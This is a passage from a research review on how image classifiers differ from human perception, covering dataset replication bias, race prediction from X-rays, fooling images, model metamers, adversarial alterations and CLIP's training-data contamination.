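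Recht and colleagues also tested whether networks or people could detect a difference between the original CIFAR-10 test set and the copy. Networks trained to tell old images from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. They had only 3,200 training images, so a larger experiment might have found a difference. Nine graduate students then labelled the images that models most often got wrong, 500 from the old test set and 115 from the new one. On average, the students were 0.8 points more accurate on the new images, while the models were 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new test set as a whole. The students' result suggests that the hard new images were no harder for people than the hard old ones, but it does not show how people's accuracy would differ between the two full sets.

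### Why the copy was harder than it looked

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the loss of accuracy on ImageNet to the attempt to match selection frequencies. A picture's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would pick it, and a sample of only about ten workers per picture gives a noisy estimate of that share.

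They compare the problem to matching coins. Suppose one pile contains coins that always land heads and another contains fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they are still fair, and another ten flips would show it.

The same thing happens with pictures. The Flickr candidates were on average less clear examples of their class than the ImageNet images, which had already passed a selection. A candidate that eight out of ten workers picked was therefore more likely to have been lucky than an ImageNet image with the same score. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues calculate how much of the copy follows the intended distribution of true selection frequencies:

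share = n / (n + α + β)

where n is the number of workers per picture, and α and β describe the spread of true frequencies among the candidates. The rest of the copy is no clearer than the unfiltered candidates. If α and β are both 2, ten workers give a share of 10/14, or 71%, and 40 workers give 91%. No finite number of workers removes the problem completely.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although ImageNetV2 had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

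Another part of the loss may come from pictures that show more than one object. The usual score accepts only one label, so a model that names a desk in a picture labelled "computer" is marked wrong even if both are there. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) tested 315 models and found losses of roughly 6 to 14 points with the usual score, 0 to 11 when any valid label counted as correct, and 0 to 6 with a score that also checks whether a model finds the other valid labels. This explanation may overlap with the previous one, since workers may be less likely to pick a picture in which the object is one of several, so the two corrections can't simply be added.

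ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed for the claim that models fail on images just like their training data. People could detect much of the difference, but only by collecting 40 judgements on each of thousands of pictures. Someone inspecting individual pictures would have had little chance of noticing it.

### Reading race from scans

Networks can detect a patient's self-reported race in medical images, although radiologists do not expect the images to contain this information. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict race using three chest X-ray collections with over 200,000 patients in total. For Asian, Black and White patients, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on X-rays from a different collection. Networks could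 also predict race from chest CT scans (AUC up to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

Gichoya and colleagues describe a widely held but unspoken belief among radiologists that this is almost impossible. They do not report testing radiologists on the task, so, unlike with the photographs, there is no human score to compare with the AUCs. Radiologists also have no reason to practise the task, and some might do better than guessing after seeing thousands of labelled examples.

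The evidence from damaged images is stronger. The researchers trained networks on X-rays filtered to leave only the finest detail. The networks still performed well on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. Reducing the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blur to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole.

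To look for the cause, Gichoya and colleagues tested how well other information about the patients predicted race without the image.

| Information used | Highest AUC for race |
|---|---|
| **Body-mass index** | 0.55 |
| **Breast density** | 0.54 |
| **Breast density and age** | 0.61 |
| **Diagnoses** | 0.61 |
| **Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together** | 0.65 |

None of these comes close to the networks' performance on chest X-rays. Bone density was another possible explanation, because earlier studies had found average differences between Black and White patients. When the researchers removed the brightest parts of the images, where bone appears, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95, though they note that some bone may have remained. Networks trained on images from one hospital site and one type of machine still worked, so traces of the hospital are unlikely to be the main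 explanation.

These tests rule out only simple versions of each explanation. Body-mass index, for example, captures much less about a person's build than an X-ray does. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of many small physical differences could still be responsible. Glocker, Jones and colleagues wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) that the features behind these predictions had yet to be uncovered.

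### Whether a diagnostic model uses race

Researchers can train a network to predict race, but the network might not use race to detect disease. One reason to worry that it would is that in one of the collections, 27% of the X-rays from White patients showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 16% of those from Black patients. A model that recognised race could use this difference as a shortcut, and would then be more likely to miss the condition in Black patients.

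Gichoya and colleagues tested whether a network trained to detect disease had also learned features that predict race. They replaced only its last layer, which turns the learned features into an answer, and trained the new layer to predict race. It succeeded, which they saw as a sign that diagnostic models may use race in their decisions.

Glocker and colleagues, who studied the same X-rays, argue that the test cannot show this. Suppose a network computes two unrelated features, x₁ and x₂, that vary equally. The last layer might use x₁ + x₂ to detect disease, while x₁ − x₂ indicates race. A new layer could then predict race perfectly from the two features, but the diagnosis would not depend on race, because the sum carries no information about the difference. To find out whether a model uses race, researchers have to examine how its last layer weighs the features and how its errors differ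 between groups.

Earlier studies had found that models wrongly classify Black patients as healthy more often than White patients. Glocker and colleagues confirmed that error rates varied between groups, but part of the gap disappeared when they balanced the test patients for race, age and how common the disease was. They do not claim that the remaining gap is harmless.

### Do explanations reveal what people miss?

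Software that explains a model's answers might point out features that people cannot see in the image. Heatmaps revealed some of the shortcuts in medical models, such as the reliance on markers in COVID-19 detectors, but those researchers were already looking for shortcuts. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help someone who does not know what to look for.

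The researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age. For other networks, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on its shortcut, they added the shortcut to images of other classes and measured how often the network's answer switched to the class linked with the shortcut. They counted a network as defective if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

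They then compared heatmaps with two other kinds of explanation:

- Concept tests measure how much the model depends on a property that the user names, such as stripes.
- Training-example rankings list the training images that most influenced the answer.

Heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the network relied on it. But they often highlighted the tag for normal networks too, which could lead a user to reject a sound model. When the image contained no tag, they gave little sign that the network was defective. Concept tests produced fewer false alarms, but a user has to think of the right concept first. Neither method worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

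In the second part of the study, 200 people assessed models that identify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants knew that the model might rely on a shortcut and which shortcuts were possible. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings. A good explanation should lower the rating for the defective model.

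| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, with warning | Defective model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None, only the model's answers** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Heatmaps** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Concept tests** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Training-example rankings** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who saw concept tests and had been given a warning clearly rejected the defective model. Even without a warning, heatmaps and concept tests still lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, while the normal model stayed at 4. This suggests that some participants noticed a problem, but a rating of 3 is neutral and would not necessarily stop anyone from using the model. The training-example rankings seem to have made people more cautious about both models.

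The participants were not radiologists and did not know the models well, so a specialist team might do better. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also directly challenges *Post hoc Explanations*. Its subtitle suggests that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to score and compare kinds of explanation when the user does not know the shortcut. Such a score can measure how much information an explanation contains, but a person still has to notice and understand that information.

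The scans from which networks recognised race are a harder case than a planted tag. Gichoya and colleagues made heatmaps for these networks too, and found no region that consistently accounted for the predictions. When they covered the highlighted areas, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67. A heatmap can show which part of an image a model relies on but not what it detects there, as with the glaucoma shortcut. For race, the heatmaps did not narrow down the location either.

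## Why are models confident about images that people cannot recognise?

Image models usually report a confidence with each answer, which is the probability they give to the label they chose. A confidence of 99% does not show that the input resembles the training data. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) demonstrated this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* by making "fooling images", which networks label with near certainty although people cannot recognise the object.

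The researchers made the pictures with an evolutionary algorithm. A program made random changes to a picture and gave the result to a trained network. If the new picture received a higher confidence score for any class than all earlier pictures had, the program kept it as the best example of that class and could alter it again later. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, but the procedure did not require them.

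When the program could change each pixel independently, its images looked like television static. A network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST classified such images with 99.99% confidence within 50 generations. AlexNet, an early network trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.6%, though it reached 99% for 45 of them. When the program drew regular patterns instead, such as stripes and repeated shapes, AlexNet's median confidence was 88.1%, similar to its confidence in natural photographs.

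The patterned images were partly specific to one network. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of the images, but both were over 99% confident about just 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on about a fifth of them. Some of the images also had visible features of the class, such as the red stitching on a white background in the "baseball" image.

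Nguyen and colleagues then added fooling images to the training data as an extra class and trained new networks. For digits, 15 rounds of this did not help, because the program kept producing new images that fooled them. For ImageNet, the median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, drawn by the same kind of program, into the extra class, because it had learned to detect the style of the drawings rather than whether they showed anything.

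### What a confidence figure measures

A classifier estimates how likely each label is given the input, p(y|x), but not how common the input is, p(x). Nguyen and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation for their results.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs by a single measurement x. Cats and dogs are equally common, and x follows a normal distribution with mean 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Bayes' rule gives

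p(cat|x) = p(x|cat) / (p(x|cat) + p(x|dog)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

For an average cat, with x = 1, the confidence is 88%. For x = 6 it is 99.999%, although only about one cat in 3.5 million has a value that high. The confidence depends only on how much more common a value is among cats than among dogs, and x = 6 is about 160,000 times more common among cats. The model would also classify a toaster with x = 6 as a cat, because the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" have to add up to 1.

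An MNIST picture has 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey, so there are about 10^1,888 possible pictures, and the training set contains 60,000. The network has to classify every possible picture as a digit. The region it assigns to "3" therefore extends far beyond anything that looks like a handwritten 3, and a search can find unrecognisable images there that the network labels "3" with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model which also estimated p(x), the probability of the input itself, could lower its confidence for rare inputs, but no such model could handle ImageNet at the time.

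### Fragments of real photographs

The scattered pixels described at the start of the report also look meaningless, but each one comes unchanged from a real photograph. Carter and colleagues chose them by working backwards from the whole picture:

1. Blank each remaining pixel in turn and record the network's confidence in its original answer.
2. Permanently blank the pixel whose loss does the least harm to that confidence.
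3. Repeat until only 5% of the pixels are left, which is about 51 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 picture.

For an ImageNet picture of 89,401 pixels, this would take about 4 billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues instead estimated the effect of all the pixels at once and removed 100 at a time until 10% remained.

For comparison, they made fragments from randomly chosen pixels. They also trained new networks on each kind of fragment. The table gives the accuracy of three network designs.

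| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 5% of pixels | Inception v3, ImageNet, 10% of pixels | ResNet-50, ImageNet, 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained and tested on whole pictures** | 95.2% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| **Trained on whole pictures, tested on chosen pixels** | 94.8% | 73.9% | 45.1% |
| **Trained on whole pictures, tested on random pixels** | 10.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| **Trained and tested on chosen pixels** | 95.0% | 71.4% | 65.7% |
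| **Trained and tested on random pixels** | 51.3% | 64.5% | 55.7% |

The first two networks lost little accuracy on the chosen pixels, but ResNet-50 lost a lot. On random pixels, the networks trained on whole pictures did little or no better than guessing, so they cannot classify fragments in general, and their success depends on which pixels remain. The CIFAR-10 network was on average 1.6 percentage points more confident about the chosen pixels than about the whole pictures, which can happen because the procedure favours any removal that raises confidence.

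The results for new networks show that a small fraction of a picture contains real information about its label. But the results for chosen pixels probably overstate how much. An existing network chose the pixels in both the training and test pictures, so the choice itself can reveal that network's answer. For example, a ResNet-20 trained on whole CIFAR-10 pictures scored 92.5%, while one trained on only 51 of each picture's 1,024 pixels, chosen by a ResNet-18, scored 94.9%, almost exactly the ResNet-18's own accuracy. Those 51 pixels could hardly be more useful than the whole picture unless their selection revealed something about the ResNet-18's answer. With random pixels, which don't have this problem, new networks still classified about half of the CIFAR-10 fragments correctly.

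The four people in the study also saw larger fragments of the same CIFAR-10 pictures. Their accuracy rose from 19.2% with 5% of the pixels to 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. People score roughly 94% on whole pictures. The comparison with the new networks is uneven, because those networks were trained on a full training set of fragments and the people saw no labelled examples. Carter and colleagues did not test people on ImageNet fragments, and someone might well recognise a large photograph from a random tenth of its pixels.

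Pixels chosen to keep one network confident are often not enough for a second, because a photograph contains many patterns that are each enough to identify it, and networks with different random starting weights learn to rely on different ones. The procedure keeps the pixels the first network needs and removes most of those the second would have used. When Carter and colleagues averaged the outputs of several networks, the combined model needed larger fragments to reach the same confidence, as expected if each network responds to its own patterns.

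Some of the ImageNet fragments have a more familiar explanation, which is that models learn to associate objects with their surroundings. The pixels that were enough for a model to predict "pizza" were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky. People can see the plate or the sky in the full photograph, but would not treat either as proof of a pizza or a traffic light.

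### Noise that matches a photograph inside the network

In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks.

Each layer of a network produces a set of numbers called activations. Feather and colleagues recorded the activations A that a photograph caused at one layer. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels over 24,000 steps until its activations A′ were close to A, by reducing

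mismatch = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

Later layers receive only what the chosen layer passes on, so their activations match too, and the network gives the noise the same label as the photograph. Activations in earlier layers can differ. If people can't recognise the resulting image, the network must have discarded differences that matter to people by the chosen layer.

In the experiments, people saw an image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They recognised at least about 89% of the natural photographs. For most networks, metamers from the early layers closely resembled the photographs and were recognisable to people. People's accuracy declined with metamers from deeper layers and was close to guessing for the last ones, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard networks in the main tests, including five trained on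 larger datasets. It also happened with networks that recognise spoken words, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues found that neither training without labels nor training on the repainted pictures that weaken texture bias closed the gap. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable to people for every vision network they tested, but training with random alterations of the same size did not have the same effect. Even after adversarial training, people recognised metamers from late layers less well than photographs, and having only 16 options to choose from probably raised their scores.

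Like people, other networks failed to recognise most metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across many networks and layers, other networks mostly recognised the same metamers that people did. The mismatch therefore seems to come mainly from the peculiarities of each network rather than from a way of processing images that all networks share and people lack.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this idea by matching one image to a photograph's activations in several networks in turn. Even metamers from late layers were recognisable when made with a group of CNNs, but not when made with a single network. The method failed with a group of transformers, so combining networks does not always remove their peculiarities. Recognisability was measured by whether networks gave the metamer the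 same label as the photograph, which is only a substitute for asking people.

### Large changes that leave the answer unchanged

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered photographs heavily while keeping the network's answer the same, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, an alteration of size 16 is about as large as the picture's own content.

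Borji made the images with a ResNet-18 and gave them to a separately trained network, VGG-11, and to five people. For comparison, the table includes pictures with random noise of the same size.

| Size of the alteration | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18, altered pictures** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **VGG-11, altered pictures** | 93% | 97% | 80% | 64% | 49% |
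| **VGG-11, random noise** | 93% | 54% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| **People, altered pictures** | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| **People, random noise** | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 5% |

ResNet-18's confidence stayed at about 100% throughout. Its accuracy was perfect because Borji kept only the images that the network still gave their original label. That label counts as correct because it describes the photograph Borji started from. If nothing recognisable remains, a person who answers "cannot tell" is arguably more correct than the network.

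The human results are only a rough guide because they rest on 260 judgements, with just 12 for the most heavily altered pictures. That is too few judgements to show whether people find these pictures easier or harder than pictures with random noise. VGG-11 clearly did better on the altered pictures than on the noisy ones, so the altered pictures must have kept some useful information from the original photographs.

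Altered images made from larger photographs were much more specific to one network. VGG-16 gave the original label to only about 10% of moderately altered images made with a ResNet-152, and to none of the most heavily altered ones. With simple digits, however, a second network still recognised 94% of the images after large alterations.

Confidence-based OOD detectors flagged none of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, even though Borji had set them to flag 5% of ordinary ones. These detectors flag pictures that the model classifies with low confidence, and the ResNet-18's confidence was high. A detector that used activations inside the network flagged all of the altered pictures, but Borji found that an attacker can evade it. Adversarial training did not help. A network trained this way kept its answer on heavily altered pictures just as reliably, although the same kind of training had made metamers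 more recognisable.

### Real signal and manufactured confidence

These images look equally strange to people, but they relate differently to the training data. A random tenth of a photograph's pixels comes from an image in the training distribution, and no one chose those pixels for the answer they produce. If a new network learns to classify such fragments, they must contain patterns that go with the labels in real photographs, and they are in-distribution for that network. A network trained on whole photographs was trained on the same patterns, but never with the surrounding pixels blanked out, and this difference makes it classify the fragments poorly.

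Metamers, fooling images and Borji's altered pictures come from a search that checks the network's response at every step and stops when that response is the desired one. The network's confidence is a result of this search, so it cannot be evidence that the image resembles the training data.

Many images fall somewhere in between. Carter's pixels are all real, but a search chose which ones to keep. A fooling image can contain real features, such as the stitching on a baseball. Ilyas and colleagues found that imperceptible alterations can also contain patterns that predict the labels of ordinary photographs. A useful check is to test the image on a network that wasn't used to make it. If that network gives the same answer, the image probably contains something that networks generally learn from the data. If it doesn't, the answer may depend on a quirk of the first network, although real patterns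 can also fail this check, as Carter's pixels show.

### Can people guess the network's label?

The claim that people cannot recognise fooling images has been controversial. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 of the patterned fooling images and asked them to guess which label a machine had given each. When choosing between the machine's label and a random label from the set, people picked the machine's 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. Most people also beat chance when they chose from all 48 labels, and even when the question was simply "What is this?".

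Zhou and Firestone argue that the images share visible features with the objects that models name. They compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. A person can make that distinction, but a network has to pick the best label on its list. A confident "bagel" label may therefore mean only that a golden blob looks more like a bagel than like any other object on the list.

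Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of people who did better than chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, chance is one match, so someone with two matches and 46 misses counted as agreeing with the machine. By this measure, Dujmović and colleagues calculate, about 45% of blindfolded people would agree with it. They report the average share of matching answers instead:

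| Task in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine's label or a random label** | 74% | 50% |
| **Machine's first or second choice** | 62% | 50% |
| **All 48 labels** | 10% | 2% |
| **Match a label to one of eight static images** | 29% | 12.5% |

None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half of the images. A few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, looked like the object the machine named, but for 21 of the 48, people agreed with the machine no more often than chance.

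Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour and simple shapes to rule out unlikely labels. They tested this by showing people ten of the images with four possible labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the image, this fell to 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. For example, "table lamp" was one of the wrong labels for an orange curve that the network called "volcano". The researchers had picked these labels to be tempting, so some fall was inevitable. But the network had the same labels among its 1,000 options and was still over 99% confident in its answer.

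People also did no better than chance at matching newly generated static images to labels. They did no better with images that nearly all of ten networks labelled the same way. Two of those networks picked at random would agree on an image more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the other labels were plausible too.

There is better evidence that networks and people respond alike to some small alterations of ordinary photographs (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*). But the effect on people can be small. In an earlier experiment that Dujmović and colleagues describe, the alterations reduced people's accuracy by less than 10% when photographs were flashed for about 70 milliseconds, while networks misclassified the altered photographs with high confidence.

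The two sides disagree less about fooling images than their papers' titles suggest. Zhou and Firestone accept that people would probably not identify most of these images without some idea of the possible labels. Given two labels, a person can often tell which one the network assigned. But someone who comes across a strange image in practice rarely has such a short list, and usually cannot predict the network's label or confidence.

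## When is something that looks unusual to people common in the training data?

Sketches, paintings and cartoons look very different from photographs, but unlike fooling images they are common on the web, where developers collect training images for many newer models. To such a model, a sketch may be an ordinary input. (Text has a similar case in ciphers, some of which are common online and others rare.)

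### Sketches as a test of unfamiliar input

ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so researchers took models trained on it and tested them on sketches, paintings, cartoons and other drawn images of objects. The models did poorly, although people usually recognize such pictures easily.

CLIP did much better. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million images with their accompanying text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest match, so it needs no training on ImageNet. Models are usually less accurate on other image collections, including renditions, than on ImageNet, and CLIP reduced this gap by up to 75%. Many researchers took such results as evidence that CLIP can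 handle kinds of image that were absent from its training data.

Radford and colleagues were more cautious, noting that the large and varied training data might explain the result. They also reported that CLIP did poorly on images that were new to it, the handwritten digits of MNIST. These look ordinary to anyone who can read, but they found almost nothing like them in the training data. CLIP got 88% of the digits right, fewer than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. In their view, CLIP's approach avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs by relying on the assumption that, with enough training data, nearly every input will be in-distribution, and the digits show how easily that assumption fails.

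A later experiment also suggested that CLIP's robustness came from its training data. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on ImageNet pictures with captions. These models did no better on renditions and other shifts than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures, and far worse than OpenAI's CLIP. Learning from text was therefore not enough to explain CLIP's success. But OpenAI's data might have helped because they contained more varied photographs or because they contained renditions.

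### Removing the closest matches

Radford and colleagues checked whether CLIP had been trained on its test images. They searched the training data for copies of images from 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The copies seldom changed overall accuracy on a test set by more than 0.1 percentage points. But a search for copies would not find a different drawing of the same object.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues looked for such near matches. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions about as large as OpenAI's, and trained their own CLIP models on a version without duplicates. They tested on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50,000 sketches of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They measured how similar two pictures were by comparing their CLIP embeddings, with 1 as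 the maximum. Similar training images clearly helped. CLIP was right 35% of the time when the closest match for a sketch had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of the time when the training data contained a duplicate.

The researchers then made LAION no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet is:

1. For each test sketch, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.
2. Delete every LAION picture that is more similar to the sketch than that one.
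3. Train a new CLIP model on what remains.

This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. Many of the removed pictures were similar to a test sketch without being copies of it. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model that did equally well on photographs would get roughly 14% of the sketches right, so the closest matches could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

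Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out that their method left some sketches in the training data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, for example, they removed similar sketches of dogs but not sketches of other animals and objects. CLIP might have learned from the remaining sketches how a drawing relates to the thing it shows.

### Removing the whole style

The training data can therefore compromise a test by containing copies of the test images (duplicate contamination) or other images in the same style, whatever their subject (style contamination). *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), written a year later by much the same team, tested for style contamination. This required finding the renditions among 200 million pictures.

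One researcher first labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by texture. A picture counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, even if it was grainy or watermarked, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, counted as ambiguous. Two other researchers relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, and the majority verdict matched the original label 93% of the time.

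The team then trained one classifier to find natural images and another to find renditions. They set each threshold so that 98% of the images a classifier selected from a validation set were of the right kind. Such strict thresholds miss many images, and the rendition classifier found only 35% of the renditions in that set. The strict figures below are therefore minimums for natural images and renditions, while the default thresholds give a more balanced estimate.

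| | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LAION, strict thresholds** | 28.4% | 7.9% | 63.7% |
| **LAION, default thresholds** | 60.7% | 13.9% | 25.4% |
| **ImageNet, strict thresholds** | 36.0% | 0.4% | 63.6% |
| **ImageNet, default thresholds** | 89.2% | 1.2% | 9.6% |

At least 7.9% of the LAION sample were renditions. That is about 16 million pictures, twelve times as many as in ImageNet's training set. The true share may be far higher, because the researchers labelled 19,000 pictures, which they describe as a random sample, and about 26% were renditions. They also applied the strict thresholds to a dataset from the 2023 study, which lacked the closest matches to six test sets. At least 6.4% of the pictures in that dataset, or about 12 million, were renditions.

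They next trained CLIP on the 57 million pictures that the strict classifier had accepted as natural. They trained two more models for comparison, one on a random LAION sample of the same size and one on the natural pictures with 13 million replaced by renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because some tests of renditions contained photographs. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

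| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural images only** | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| **Random LAION sample** | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| **Natural images and 13 million renditions** | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Removing renditions from training cut accuracy on them by more than half and slightly raised accuracy on natural images. Adding more natural images did not close the gap. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained on natural images consistently had about 40% of the other model's accuracy on most rendition tests.

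The comparison with the random sample is imperfect because that sample also contains ambiguous pictures, which may help with renditions. The last row of the table avoids this problem, since neither of its source sets contains pictures that the classifiers found ambiguous. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not check whether the natural images and the renditions show the same objects, so some of the loss could come from missing objects rather than a missing style. The "natural" training set also probably still contained some renditions, since about 5% of the pictures that the classifier accepted as natural in fresh test data were not. These leftover renditions likely made the loss smaller than it would have been without them.

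Photographs evidently teach a model something about drawings, but much less than CLIP's original scores suggested. A model trained almost entirely on photographs got 17.8% right on the rendition tests, where guessing would get at most 0.5% because there are at least 200 classes. The researchers also found that a model needs far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy if it has learned from more photographs. Their conclusion that training on web data creates only an illusion of generalisation is therefore a little too strong.

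### Combining a known style with a known object

A model that has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats might be able to recognise a sketch of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) by controlling which objects appeared in which style. Every training set contained photographs of all the objects. The researchers then added drawn images and tested each model on the same sketches.

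| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 19.5% |
| **Four other drawn styles, such as paintings and clip art** | 30.1% |
| **The four styles, and sketches of some other objects in the test's list of answers** | 28.1% |
| **The four styles, and sketches of objects outside the list of answers** | 36.9% |
| **The four styles, and sketches of the tested objects themselves** | 44.3% |

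Adding other drawn styles helped a lot, even without any sketches. Surprisingly, in the third row, adding sketches of some objects made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using a shortcut. A model that has seen sketches of cats but never of dogs may learn that a sketch always shows one of the objects it has seen sketched, and so call a sketched dog a cat. When the objects sketched in training were not available as answers, the model could not make this mistake, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. The sketches in that case came from a different collection, which may explain part of the gain.

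The gap between the first and last rows is 24.8 points. Other styles closed 43% of it, and adding harmless sketches raised that to 70%. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this kind of recombination may explain why CLIP did so well in 2023 after losing its closest matches. CLIP had still seen millions of drawings, and it could combine what it learned from them with photographs of the missing objects.

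Models trained on photographs alone generalised to a similar degree in the two studies. In the first study, a model trained without renditions had 45% of the accuracy of one trained on the random LAION sample (17.8% against 39.6%), and in this one it had 44% of the highest score (19.5% against 44.3%). The close agreement is partly luck, since the training data and tests differ.

Recombination can also fail almost completely. Kempf and colleagues repeated the experiment with rough doodles. A model trained on doodles of some objects correctly identified 50.7% of new doodles of those objects, but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects. It had seen those other objects in photographs and other drawn styles. The researchers found that the model used a more separate set of neurons for doodles than for other styles. This could explain why its knowledge of the other objects did not carry over to doodles,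 but they did not show that the separation caused the failure.

CLIP is better at combining objects with each other. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) collected test pictures whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never all together. CLIP matched captions to these pictures about as well as to pictures with familiar combinations. Its success depended on the geometric mean of how often each object occurred in training, which is low if any of the objects is rare. For example, two objects that occur 1,000,000 times and 100 times have a geometric mean of √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000, far below their ordinary average of about 500,000. Some of the combinations were probably not new, because the method counted an object as present in a training picture only if the caption also named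 it. The method also can't detect styles, so the study provides little evidence about sketches.

These results suggest that variety in the training data matters more than size. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reached the same conclusion from controlled experiments. Models learned to recombine properties when they were trained on more varied combinations, but not when they were only given more data.

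### Blur, compression and invented distortions

Damaged photographs, like sketches, are now common in training data. ImageNet-C, a standard test of robustness, adds effects such as noise, blur and compression to ImageNet photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found similar damage in the LAION training data, so a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a model can handle something new.

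They therefore invented six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with stickers. A large CLIP-based model correctly sorted 99.8% of undistorted pictures into 16 broad categories, but its accuracy on the distorted ones ranged from 24.6% with stickers to 88.2% with a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

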